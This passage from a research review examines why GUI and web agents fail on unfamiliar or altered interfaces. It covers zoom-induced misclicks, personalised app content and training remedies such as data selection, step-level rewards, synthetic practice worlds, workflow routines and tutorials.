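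Each step had two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational one gives the target's position relative to something else, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'".

The three models tested have seven billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-VL is a general model, UI-TARS-1.5 is a version of it with extensive training on screens, and GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 after further training that rewarded clicks inside the target. The table gives each model's accuracy, which is the percentage of clicks that landed inside the target, averaged over runs with and without written reasoning. The last three columns give the drop in accuracy in percentage points, and a negative number means the model improved.

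| Model and instruction | Original page | 70% zoom | Drop: zoom | Drop: new style | Drop: smaller text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1, direct | 92.8 | 89.2 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| GTA1, relational | 65.8 | 57.8 | 7.9 | −0.3 | 1.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, direct | 91.0 | 84.9 | 6.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |
| UI-TARS-1.5, relational | 35.0 | 29.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, direct | 86.9 | 83.6 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
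| Qwen2.5-VL, relational | 45.0 | 40.1 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Zooming out lowered accuracy in every row, and the drop was statistically significant in 9 of 12 comparisons. The new style had a significant effect in only one comparison and the smaller text in none.

Average accuracy hardly changed with the new style, but 15% of individual results did, with 378 clicks going from right to wrong and 320 from wrong to right. The zoom changed about as many results, but 485 went from right to wrong and only 241 from wrong to right. Some of these changes are probably chance, since a second evaluation of the unmodified UI-TARS gave slightly different figures.

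The wording of the instruction affected accuracy far more than the look of the page. Relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS. A model can often follow a direct instruction by looking for matching text, but this sometimes fails. When told to click the "First Name" text box, one model clicked the label above it.

UI-TARS did better than Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions but worse with relational ones, despite its extra training on screens. Written reasoning reduced the gap between UI-TARS's scores on the two kinds of instruction from 63 to 49 points. GTA1 did worse with written reasoning in every condition, possibly because it had been trained to output only coordinates.

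### Clicks where the target used to be

If a page shrinks towards its top left corner, a button centred 1,000 pixels across and 600 down moves to 700 across and 420 down. Wang and colleagues observed models clicking whatever was now at the target's old position. They conclude that the models had memorised positions at a fixed scale instead of learning what the controls do.

The models saw each version of a page separately, so they couldn't have remembered the button's position from an earlier screenshot in the test. Any expectation about where the button should be must have come from training, which is plausible because Mind2Web uses popular websites. But the researchers don't report how often models clicked the old position, and some wrong clicks would land there by chance.

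Smaller targets could also explain the drop in accuracy. At 70% zoom, a button has about half its original area ($0.7^2 = 0.49$), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss it. The new style shuffled the buttons, yet accuracy fell by less than three points, which is some evidence against position memory as the main explanation. Testing at 130% zoom would separate the two explanations better, because the buttons would move but also become easier to hit.

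Position and appearance also affect what agents choose when several items would do. In *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had four agents pick an item from pages of laptops, headphones, hotels or news articles. They changed the look or position of one item but not its content. OpenAI's computer-using agent picked that item in 36.4% of trials on the original pages, in 49.6% when it had an orange background and in 5.5% when it was in a sidebar.

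The agent's written reasoning still mentioned the sidebar item in 45% of trials, so the agent had often noticed it and picked something else. None of these clicks was a grounding error, because the agent was free to choose. But if a user asks for "a hotel in San Francisco", the page's design may partly determine which one the agent books.

Selecting elements by identifier would prevent clicks that miss by a few pixels, but the agent could still select the wrong element. *RealGUINoise* (2026) compared two phone agents that both received structured information about the screen. They coped very differently with disturbances to the interface, so this information alone was not enough to make an agent reliable.

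### Why training on altered pages did not help

A natural remedy is to train the model on pages with many different designs, so that position and colour stop being useful clues. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS-1.5, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, in this case 0.042% of the total. Another model filtered the training examples.

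| Further training | Accuracy on original pages | Drop at 70% zoom, direct | Drop at 70% zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 examples, all changes | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| 6,500 examples, zoom and smaller text | 63.1% | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| 25,000 examples, all changes, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 25,000 examples, all changes, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 ordinary examples, one pass | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

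None of the training made the model noticeably less sensitive to zoom. Wang and colleagues report that more data made the model worse, but judging by the table, the number of passes seems to have mattered more. On the original pages, one pass over 25,000 examples lowered the score by 0.4 points, and three passes lowered it by 1.9.

Researchers suggest two reasons for the failure. The small number of trainable parameters may have been enough for the model to learn quirks of the altered pages but not a general skill. The training also rewarded the model only for reproducing the correct answer as text, so it didn't directly teach the model how elements are positioned relative to each other.

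Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test either, because the researchers didn't train more parameters or use a different training objective on the same examples. The examples may also have been part of the problem. Only one in eight of the 25,000 came from a zoomed page, and the filter may have removed difficult screens that the model could have learned most from.

GTA1 scored 65.8% with relational instructions, compared with 35.0% for UI-TARS. This suggests that rewarding successful clicks can help, although GTA1 also had different training data. But zooming out lowered GTA1's accuracy on those instructions by 7.9 points, the largest drop of any model. All three models are small and closely related, so these results may not hold for current commercial agents.

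### When each user's screen is different

An app can look unfamiliar even if its design never changes, because each user has different orders, chats and recommendations. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* examined this using 103,199 recorded steps from 83 people's phones. The researchers grouped consecutive steps on the same screen into segments, and counted a segment as successful only if the model got every action right. Across six open models, the average success rate was 4.88 points lower in segments with text that appeared for only one user of that app.

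In one of these recordings, the user wanted the delivery status of their first order. The right action was to tap "Track package", but the agent tapped the shop's name. It had correctly identified what the user wanted to know but wrongly predicted that the shop's name would lead to the order's details.

The tasks, apps and segment lengths also differed, so the 4.88 points don't measure the effect of personal content. The definition of "user-specific" is broad enough to include times and numbers, and 86% of segments met it. The scoring may also have hidden some errors, because a tap counted as correct if its distance from the recorded tap was up to 14% of the screen's diagonal. On a 1,080 by 2,400 pixel phone screen, that is about 370 pixels, enough to reach a neighbouring item.

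For a controlled test, *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* filled ten simulated apps with content for ten invented users. An app's structure and controls stayed the same, but its posts, songs or chats matched each user's interests. Half of the tasks had a common target, such as the same Reddit post for everyone, with the same instruction. The other half had a personal target from the user's own content. Each agent attempted 120 tasks for each user:

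| Agent | Tasks completed | Tasks completed for all ten users | Sub-goals achieved, shared content | Sub-goals achieved, user-specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 48.5% | 22.5% | 79.7% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.6% | 19.2% | 79.3% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 22.5% | 74.6% | 67.6% |
| AutoGLM | 53.7% | 21.7% | 85.3% | 69.9% |
| MAI-UI | 53.4% | 25.8% | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 49.5% | 16.7% | 77.4% | 69.1% |

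The agents completed about half of the tasks on average, but only about a fifth for all ten users. With common targets, where the request was the same for every user, the highest and lowest success rates among users differed by 6.9 percentage points. This is weak evidence that some users' screens are harder overall, because chance could produce a gap of about this size with 360 runs per user.

Agents' sub-goal completion rate was 12 percentage points lower on screens with user-specific content. Some of this difference probably comes from the kind of step involved, since finding one post in a long feed is harder than opening a tab that is in the same place for every user.

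The comparison between common and personal targets is fairer because both involve the same kinds of step in the same apps. On screens with user-specific content, agents' success rate on sub-goals was 14.4 points lower when the target was personal. This is probably because personal targets appear among more similar items. In a gardener's feed, the post the user wants may be surrounded by other posts about flowers, while a common target is more likely to stand out.

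Agents often chose one of these competing items, especially before the right one was visible. In one run, the agent opened a Reddit post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, the agent picked the wrong video from the list even though the right one was already on the screen. Both instructions named the target exactly, so these failures differ from those where the user leaves out a preference.

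### Hidden commands and small targets

An agent can also fail because the control isn't on the screen yet. Besides hidden operation blindness and grounding errors, Choi and colleagues use two broader categories of failure. A *cognitive failure* is a mistake about the task or its progress, such as pursuing the wrong goal or stopping too early. A *visual state misunderstanding* is a mistake about what is on the screen, such as believing that a menu is open when it is closed.

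GPT-5.4-mini attempted 316 desktop tasks from OSWorld, a standard benchmark, and 50 browser tasks from WebForge. Hidden operation blindness affected 67.1% of the OSWorld tasks but only 8.0% of the WebForge tasks. The grounding error rate, however, was lower on OSWorld (27.5%) than on WebForge (70.0%). In a third test, AgentNetBench, which scores single actions on recorded screens, visual state misunderstanding was the most common failure, at 45.1%.

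Desktop and web interfaces are designed differently, so agents face different problems on each. A desktop program may have hundreds of commands, most of them in menus, side panels and keyboard shortcuts. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to add a "dissolve" transition to a slide. It looked in the "Slide" menu, but the setting was behind an icon in the right-hand sidebar. Web pages usually show their controls directly, so an agent has less to find but must hit smaller targets that are closer together.

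These percentages are shares of all tasks, including successful ones, and one task can have several labels. The agent failed more often on WebForge, where it completed one task in 50, so some of the difference in grounding errors comes from having more failures to label. The difference is still large among failed tasks alone, where grounding errors affected about a third on OSWorld and 71% on WebForge.

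The labels also don't identify which error caused a failure. On OSWorld, cognitive failures affected 82.6% of tasks and visual misunderstandings 73.1%, both more than hidden operations. In one example, the agent had to start a video stream in the VLC media player. It opened the right window, missed the "Play" button and then assumed the video was playing. Under the labelling rules, the missed click is a grounding error and the false assumption is a cognitive failure. Many of the tasks labelled with cognitive failures may therefore have first gone wrong for another reason.

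Choi and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show the agent screenshots from earlier, similar tasks:

| Share of OSWorld tasks | No memory | Full screenshots | Selected crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive failure | 82.6% | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| Visual state misunderstanding | 73.1% | 69.6% | 32.3% |
| Hidden operation blindness | 67.1% | 78.8% | 52.5% |
| Grounding error | 27.5% | 36.1% | 22.5% |
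| Task completed | 18.3% | 20.4% | 27.2% |

Full screenshots made the agent slightly more successful but increased both kinds of failure to reach a control. In an illustration based on the slide task, the agent with full screenshots identified the correct sidebar icon but clicked about 270 pixels to its left. Another version gave the agent crops showing only the part of the screen that mattered for an action, along with retrieved examples of recovery from mistakes. This version reduced all four types of failure on OSWorld, but on WebForge, where grounding errors were most common, the agent still completed only 2% of tasks.

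Other studies treat missed controls as more important. *MMBench-GUI* (2025) found that task success rose roughly in line with grounding accuracy, and called grounding the main bottleneck. In *NaturalGAIA* (2025), errors in operating the interface were the largest of five categories, at 19% to 30%, even for agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5. More accurate clicking would help with many of these errors, but it wouldn't show an agent that a setting is behind a sidebar icon.

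### When a missed click looks like a misread goal

If a user asks for a table on Friday and the agent books one on Saturday, the agent may have meant to click Friday and missed. When the calendar's squares are 40 pixels wide, a click 25 pixels to the right of Friday's centre selects Saturday. The user sees only a confirmation for the wrong day and will probably conclude that the agent misunderstood the request.

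In a test by Cai and colleagues, one agent had to export a spreadsheet as a CSV file, a plain-text table. It clicked PNG, an image format, in the list of file types. The researchers describe this as a misclick, but a user might think the agent had misread the requested format.

An agent may also misread the instruction and be recorded as having missed the control. In *GUI-Perturbed*, one instruction was to click the button above a date. The model clicked the wrong button and wrote in its reasoning that this would save a cooking activity to the user's favourites, which was not part of the instruction. The benchmark counts this as a missed target, just like a click that is a few pixels off.

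A tester could repeat the failed step from the same screen and help the agent in different ways. In the booking example, these would be the likely results:

| Help from the tester | If the agent meant Friday but missed | If the agent thought the user wanted Saturday |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent which square is correct and click it | Friday | Friday |
| Ask the agent to name its target, then click that | Friday | Saturday |
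| Repeat that the user wants Friday, but let the agent click | Possibly Saturday again | Friday |

Giving the agent the correct element is the simplest test, but it corrects both the goal and the click, so it can't separate a misread goal from a missed click. A better test is to have a person click the element the agent names. Zheng and colleagues did something close to this when people matched GPT-4V's descriptions to elements on Mind2Web pages. The tester should follow the agent's words literally, without correcting a vague or mistaken description.

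Researchers can also score the written plan and the action separately. If the plan is right but the action is wrong, execution failed. If both are wrong but match, the agent carried out a mistaken plan. *Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) made this kind of comparison on three phone benchmarks. When reasoning and action disagreed, the reasoning was usually correct and the action wrong, even in strong models. This method works only if the written plan accurately reflects what the model was trying to do, which is not guaranteed.

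Cai and colleagues selected 23 phone screens on which their baseline model had written a valid next step but then issued a command to launch an app instead. They gave the model the same screenshot, instruction and written plan again, and had it produce only the action. It chose correctly in 13 cases but still failed in the other ten. The sample contains only earlier failures, so it doesn't show how common this problem is. The errors were wrong types of action, not clicks that missed their target, so giving the model better coordinates would not have corrected them.

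## Whether new training or added instructions close the gap

If agents do worse on unfamiliar sites because their training lacked something, supplying it should raise their scores more on those sites than on familiar ones. Each remedy researchers have tried therefore also tests a possible cause. More varied examples should help if training covered too few kinds of page. A different reward should help if training reinforced habits that work only on particular sites. A tutorial should help, without further training, if the agent doesn't know where things are on a new site.

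An agent can score higher on unseen sites without closing the gap. If it improves from 60% to 70% on familiar sites and from 45% to 55% on unseen ones, it has become more useful, but the gap is still 15 points. The gap can also narrow when performance gets worse, as it did in some AnyAppBench categories where the sub-goals hurt performance more in the original apps than in the unseen ones.

### More examples or better ones

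In *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents*, Li, Bishop and colleagues (2024) tested whether more training data would close the gap. They collected 15,283 phone demonstrations in 833 apps (the AndroidControl dataset, which later studies used for goal inference) and fine-tuned models on increasing amounts of this data. Accuracy in familiar apps rose fast enough that collecting more demonstrations looked like a feasible route to a reliable agent. Accuracy in unfamiliar apps rose much more slowly, so more data tended to widen the gap.

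Li and colleagues doubted that more data alone would be enough for unfamiliar apps, especially when the model received only the overall goal. AndroidControl also provides an instruction for each step, which removes most of the planning. Unfamiliar apps hurt performance more when the model had only the goal. If the controls had only been harder to find, both kinds of task should have suffered about equally, so planning was probably part of the difficulty.

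More recordings can also mean more repetition. Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *WEASEL*, started from AgentTrek, a collection of web trajectories generated from online tutorials. Some of its trajectories have 45 steps, of which only a few matter for the goal. The researchers wanted to keep steps that were relevant to the goal but different from each other, and chose the set $J$ from each trajectory that maximises

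$$\sum_{j \in J}\Phi(j) + \lambda\sum_{i<j,\; i,j \in J} D(i,j)$$

Here $\Phi(j)$ measures how closely the page at step $j$ matches the goal in meaning. $D(i,j)$ is the larger of two differences between steps $i$ and $j$, one in their pages and the other in the agent's reasoning and action. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts and is 1 in the main experiments.

Suppose a restaurant booking includes two nearly identical pages of search results, each with a relevance of 0.8, and a page for choosing a time, with a relevance of 0.7. The two results pages differ by 0.1, so keeping both would give a score of 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.7. The time page differs from the first results page by 0.5, so keeping those two would give 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.0. The method would keep the less relevant time page over the second results page because the time page adds something new.

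Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues also shortened each training page to the elements around the correct one, which makes training faster. For Qwen3-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning, they replaced the reasoning in the data with the model's own explanations of the same actions.

They then tested the models on benchmarks that played no part in the training. WebArena uses working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, MiniWob consists of small web exercises, and WorkArena tests office work. The figures are success rates in percent:

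| Model and training data | WebArena-Lite | WebArena | MiniWob | WorkArena, simpler tasks | WorkArena, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 5.5 | 5.2 | 41.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| All 52,000 steps | 10.9 | 8.7 | 44.6 | 12.1 | 0.4 |
| 10,000 random steps | 9.1 | 8.1 | 46.7 | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 selected steps | 14.5 | 9.5 | 48.0 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 16.4 | 18.0 | 61.1 | 35.2 | 1.7 |
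| All 52,000 steps | 17.7 | 18.2 | 59.4 | 33.3 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 random steps | 16.5 | 17.5 | 61.4 | 33.9 | 3.4 |
| 10,000 selected steps | 21.2 | 19.2 | 61.9 | 38.8 | 4.3 |

Training on the selected steps gave the best result in every column, using about a fifth of the data. For Qwen3-8B, training on all the data lowered the scores on MiniWob and the simpler WorkArena tasks, so more examples of web use can make a model worse on other sites. But some of the advantages are small. On the full WebArena, training on the selected steps scored about one point higher than training on all the data.

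These gains depended on relevance as well as variety. Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.5% on WebArena-Lite when steps were chosen for both, compared with 10.9% for relevance alone and 7.9% for variety alone. Variety in appearance also did not help in the experiment with altered pages, where UI-TARS-1.5 was as sensitive to zoom after further training as before.

Qwen3-8B's result depended heavily on the rewritten reasoning. Without it, selecting steps instead of using random ones raised the WebArena-Lite score only from 16.5% to 17.0%. With it, the score was 18.2% for random steps and 21.2% for selected ones. Some of the model's difficulty on unseen sites may therefore have come from being trained to imitate another model's way of reasoning, which has little to do with websites.

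The main results show higher scores on unseen sites but include no matching scores on familiar ones, so they don't show whether selection narrowed the gap or improved the models everywhere.

### Rewarding the result or the step

Agents can also learn by trial and error, which doesn't require recordings of people. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The agent attempts a task several times, a program checks the results, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the usual version, each attempt gets the weight

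$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has a weight of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. The same weight applies to every action in the attempt. If the agent opens the wrong menu and still succeeds, training reinforces the wrong menu too. A habit such as clicking the third box earns full credit wherever it happens to work.

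Du, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComputerSD*, compared this outcome-only training with a method that also judges each step. They trained two eight-billion-parameter models on desktop tasks from OSWorld, leaving out tasks in the Chrome browser and tasks that involve several applications. They also tested the models on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark on a different operating system.

| Model and training | Familiar categories | Held-out categories | Gap in points | Windows tasks |
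|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, no further training | 40.5% | 23.0% | 17.5 | 19.2% |
| Outcome-only training | 48.2% | 21.6% | 26.6 | 23.3% |
| ComputerSD | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0 | 24.5% |
| EvoCUA-8B, no further training | 47.3% | 31.6% | 15.7 | 24.4% |
| Outcome-only training | 52.2% | 30.2% | 22.0 | 24.2% |
| ComputerSD | 55.7% | 35.4% | 20.3 | 27.8% |

Outcome-only training raised Qwen's score on familiar categories by 7.7 points, but its score on held-out categories fell by 1.4 points. That drop is about two of the 139 held-out tasks, so it could be chance, but none of the improvement carried over to those categories. The same training raised Qwen's score on Windows tasks by 4.1 points, so it had learned something more general than how to complete its training tasks. EvoCUA, which had already been trained specifically for computer use, did not improve on Windows tasks.

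Much of the gap existed before this training began. The held-out tasks are probably harder, since working across several applications takes more steps. Outcome-only training widened Qwen's gap by 9.1 points, and this increase is therefore a better estimate of the advantage Qwen gained from practice than the full gap is. Some of that advantage could come from remembering individual tasks rather than knowing the programs, because the 222 familiar test tasks appear to be the same ones the agent practised on.

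ComputerSD adds another model, the analyser, which looks at the screen before and after each action. It scores the action and writes advice about what the agent should do and avoid at that point. In one example, the agent must set LibreOffice Impress to save automatically every three minutes. When the agent opens the Tools menu, the analyser's target output marks this as correct and gives the remaining steps through the options.

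The training software then compares how likely the agent's own response was without the advice and how likely it would have been with it. For each token in the response, the difference is

$$\delta = \log \pi(y \mid h, f) - \log \pi(y \mid h)$$

where $y$ is the token, $h$ is what the agent had seen and written so far, and $f$ is the advice. If $\delta$ is positive, the advice made that token more likely.

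These differences are unreliable by themselves. Du and colleagues found that more than 80% of the tokens in correct steps became less likely when the model had the advice. They therefore weight each difference by how well it agrees with the analyser's score $s$:

$$\gamma = \sigma(5s\delta)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. For a step with a score of 1, a token with a difference of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.92, while one with −0.5 gets 0.08. This step-level signal supplements the reward for completing the task. The analyser runs only during training, so the agent gets no advice from it in the final test.

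With ComputerSD, Qwen completed 27.5% of the held-out tasks, 5.9 points more than with outcome-only training, but did slightly worse on familiar tasks. EvoCUA did better with ComputerSD than with outcome-only training, by 5.2 points on held-out tasks and 3.5 on familiar ones. We would expect this pattern if rewarding whole attempts teaches habits that don't transfer. Compared with the original models, ComputerSD raised both familiar and held-out scores, but the gap between those scores widened by 2.5 points for Qwen and 4.6 for EvoCUA.

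Help from a stronger model may explain part of the advantage over outcome-only training. Kimi K3 wrote the scores and advice for 34,188 steps, and the researchers used these to fine-tune the analyser. Without this fine-tuning, Qwen's success rate over all categories was 38.0%, almost the same as the 37.9% from outcome-only training. The rate was 35.0% when they fixed the advice before the attempt and 36.6% when they removed the weights. Judging every step therefore helped only when the judgements were good and the advice fitted the screen the agent had reached.

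### Practice in artificial worlds

Trial and error on real websites is risky because the agent might send a message or buy something. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, had open models build a large set of practice computers instead. A coding agent invents a person, plans that person's days one after another, and creates the files, messages and website records the person would have left behind. The computers include copies of 15 well-known websites.

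The tasks combine use of the screen, text commands, and direct connections to services such as messaging. In one task, an audio-visual technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar. The agent confirms in a chat that the client has approved the order, then writes a script to compare the stock list with the specifications. Two products have identical specifications, so the agent has to look at their photographs to put the right one in a shopping cart. It then writes a note and messages a colleague.

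An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a practice task if the task's success check is faulty. The researchers therefore had other agents attempt each task six times, and kept it only if a program and two AI judges agreed on every attempt. To test this screening, they trained a four-billion-parameter model on tasks made without it. The model averaged 28.8% on three outside benchmarks, no better than its 29.5% before training. Training on tasks made with all the researchers' checks raised the average to 35.3%.

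The final set had 341 tasks. Two models first learned to imitate successful runs by a larger model, GLM-5.2, and then practised by trial and error. The smaller one, with four billion parameters, improved by 8.21 points on average over eight outside benchmarks. The larger one, with 35 billion, improved by 10.58:

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 69.6 | 80.8 | 11.2 |
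| WebArena | 53.5 | 67.3 | 13.7 |
| QwenClawBench | 57.9 | 61.4 | 3.6 |
| ClawEval | 38.0 | 54.7 | 16.7 |
| CUA-Gym | 53.7 | 66.0 | 12.2 |
| OSWorld | 33.2 | 49.2 | 16.1 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 13.2 | 21.7 | 8.5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.6 | 26.3 | 2.7 |

Wang and colleagues describe all eight as outside the training distribution. The tasks are different, but some of the websites may not be. The practice copies include Amazon, Apple, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights, and Online-Mind2Web, which also uses popular websites, may include some of the same ones. The copies also include all four sites on which practice with replicas had raised Fara-1.5's score by 10 points. WebArena uses its own websites, but its shop and map service resemble sites in the practice worlds.

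OSWorld is further from the training worlds because it tests desktop programs such as the image editor GIMP, and the gain there was among the largest. That doesn't necessarily mean the agent got better at using unfamiliar screens, because on OSWorld it could also run commands and scripts inside the test computer. Across the eight benchmarks, the share of its actions that used screen tools fell from 16.3% to 1.6%. That count may miss some browser control, since the agent could also operate a browser through a command-line tool.

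QwenClawBench and ClawEval gave the agent no screen controls. Leaving them out hardly changes the average gain (10.7 points), but even on the other six benchmarks, the agent may have succeeded by avoiding the interface. It could, for example, change a setting with a script instead of finding the right menu. That is useful to the user, but it isn't evidence that the agent would now find the right button on an unseen website.

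On 33 new tasks from the familiar artificial worlds, the larger model's success rate rose from 5.7% to 36.0%. This gain of 30.3 points was nearly three times the average gain outside them. The ordinary generalisation gap, the difference between scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, would mean little here because the artificial tasks were much harder to begin with.

After imitation, the first stage of training, the model completed 37.3% of the artificial tasks in its training worlds. The second stage, trial and error, left this almost unchanged at 36.0% but raised success on a common set of outside tasks from 46.2% to 48.4%. The outcome-only training of Qwen in the ComputerSD study did not produce this pattern.

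One reason may be that the reward included a little partial credit for completing parts of a task. Without this credit, the average over the eight benchmarks was 2.25 points lower. This fits ComputerSD's finding that agents learn less that carries over when only the final result is rewarded, although the two studies used different models, tasks and tools.

### Routines from earlier tasks

Developers can give a model a record of what worked before instead of changing the model itself. In *Agent Workflow Memory*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) used a language model to extract short routines from completed tasks. For example, it might extract the routine "search for a product on Amazon" from a request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and have it delivered. It replaces "dry cat food" with a blank for the product name, so the routine also fits other purchases.

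Each routine has a description and a series of steps. Each step describes the state of the page, explains what to do and gives the action. The agent receives the routines in its prompt when it starts a new task. Routines can also build on each other. For example, after learning to find a place on a map by its name, the agent extended that routine to look up the place's postcode.

The routines can come from recorded examples before the test or from the agent's own earlier attempts during it. In the second version, the agent extracts routines only from attempts that a language model judges successful. The agent can learn about an unseen website while working on it, but by the later tasks the site is no longer completely new.

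On WebArena, this version completed 35.5% of tasks with GPT-4, compared with 23.5% for the best earlier agent without handwritten guidance for those sites. In the map tasks, most of the improvement came within the first 40 attempts. To check that the agent wasn't just repeating near-identical tasks, Wang and colleagues tested it on only one task from each template. It completed 33.2% of these, while a comparable agent without routines completed 20.5%.

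WebArena doesn't compare familiar websites with unseen ones, but Mind2Web does. These are step success rates with GPT-4:

| Source of routines | Familiar websites | Unseen websites | Gap in points | Unseen domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 30.1% | 6.1 | 18.6% |
| Training examples | 45.1% | 33.7% | 11.4 | 32.6% |
| Earlier test tasks | 43.6% | 33.9% | 9.7 | 35.5% |

In tests by Wang and colleagues, routines from earlier test tasks added 7.4 points on familiar websites, 3.8 on unseen ones and 16.9 in unseen domains. They report that their method's advantage grows as the test moves further from the training data, but the gain was smaller on unseen websites than on familiar ones, so the gap between those two scores widened even though both rose.

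The large gain in unseen domains is measured against a doubtful baseline. The baseline's element accuracy is only 21.6%, close to GPT-3.5's in the original Mind2Web tests and far below GPT-4's, so it may be a GPT-3.5 result in the wrong row. In later tests by Kim and colleagues, which used a different setup, GPT-4 without any routines scored higher in unseen domains than every figure in the last column.

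The baseline scores for familiar and unseen websites also match the original results from samples of 50 tasks. The difference between gains of 7.4 and 3.8 points could easily be due to chance.

The agent's own attempts were also a poor source of routines on unseen websites. It completed only 1.6% of whole tasks there, so most of the attempts it learned from probably contained at least one step that the test marked wrong. Routines from training examples avoid this problem but describe other websites. They might show the agent that it has to enter a city and then a date, but not that the new site opens a list of airports after the city is entered.

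When Wang and colleagues let the agent run a routine as a single action, a flight-booking routine typed "New York" and moved on to the next field while the page was still waiting for a choice of airport. A routine can therefore contain the right plan and still fail if the agent doesn't check the screen while the routine runs.

### Tutorials and a look ahead

A tutorial can supply the details that a general routine lacks, such as which menu to open in a particular program. WebOne, a benchmark that Long and colleagues published in 2026, requires web agents to search for documentation before they start a task. This resembles what a person might do with unfamiliar software, but an agent can fail either because it finds the wrong page or because it can't use the right one.

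Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model When Conditioned on Tutorials*, removed most of the search problem by pairing each of 360 OSWorld tasks with a tutorial in advance. For 110 tasks, annotators found a tutorial online and checked that following it completed the task. For the other 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the instruction and a screenshot of the starting screen, searched the web, and wrote a tutorial for that exact task.

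Another experiment tested whether seeing the results of its actions in advance helps an agent. Many agents try to predict these results with a *world model*, which predicts the next screen. In the experiment, the agent proposes three actions, and the same underlying model judges them and picks one. A separate model does the grounding.

To find out how much a perfect world model could add, Nguyen and colleagues gave the judge the real future. They saved the state of the test computer, tried each proposed action, recorded the resulting screens and restored the saved state before the agent acted. Here are the success rates with a limit of 50 steps:

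| What the agent had | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutorial or judge | 34.5% | 44.9% | 65.7% |
| Tutorial | 45.6% | 51.7% | 68.2% |
| Judge | 32.5% | 47.4% | 65.1% |
| Tutorial and judge | 46.8% | 57.4% | 71.0% |
| Tutorial, judge and real screens one step ahead | 43.1% | 57.5% | 70.7% |
| Tutorial, judge and real screens three steps ahead | 47.5% | 58.0% | 72.3% |

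Without a judge, tutorials added 11.1 points for the smallest model, 6.8 for the 32-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen3.8-27B did best without tutorials and gained least from them, perhaps because its training had already covered more about the programs.

The tutorials helped mainly by improving the actions the agent proposed. With the 32-billion-parameter model, success rose from 47.4% to 47.9% when only the judge had the tutorial, and to 55.4% when only the part that proposes actions had it. The judge chooses among three proposed actions, so it can't pick the right menu if none of them includes it.

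These gains fit the idea that agents lack knowledge of particular programs. AnyAppBench's sub-goals, which named no buttons or menus, had hardly helped small agents in new apps. But the tutorials supplied more than facts about the interface, because most came from another AI model that had read the task and could work out a plan for it. A fairer test would compare a plan without interface details, the same plan with those details, and a general manual for the program.

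The test also doesn't separate familiar programs from unfamiliar ones, so it can't show whether tutorials narrow the gap. The tutorials did raise the overall score for all three models. If missing knowledge causes the gap, the same kind of tutorial should help more in an app new to the agent than in one it has practised on.

When the agent had a tutorial and a judge, seeing three steps ahead added 0.6 to 1.3 points, about as much as the scores varied between runs. Seeing one step ahead made almost no difference for the two larger models, and the smallest scored lower with it. Without a tutorial, looking ahead did help the 32-billion-parameter model. A tutorial can describe what an action will lead to, so a preview of the next screen adds less.

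In the remaining failures, Nguyen and colleagues found that even with the real future screens, the judge often failed to recognise that the agent had made progress or had already completed the task. A more accurate world model would therefore not solve this problem.
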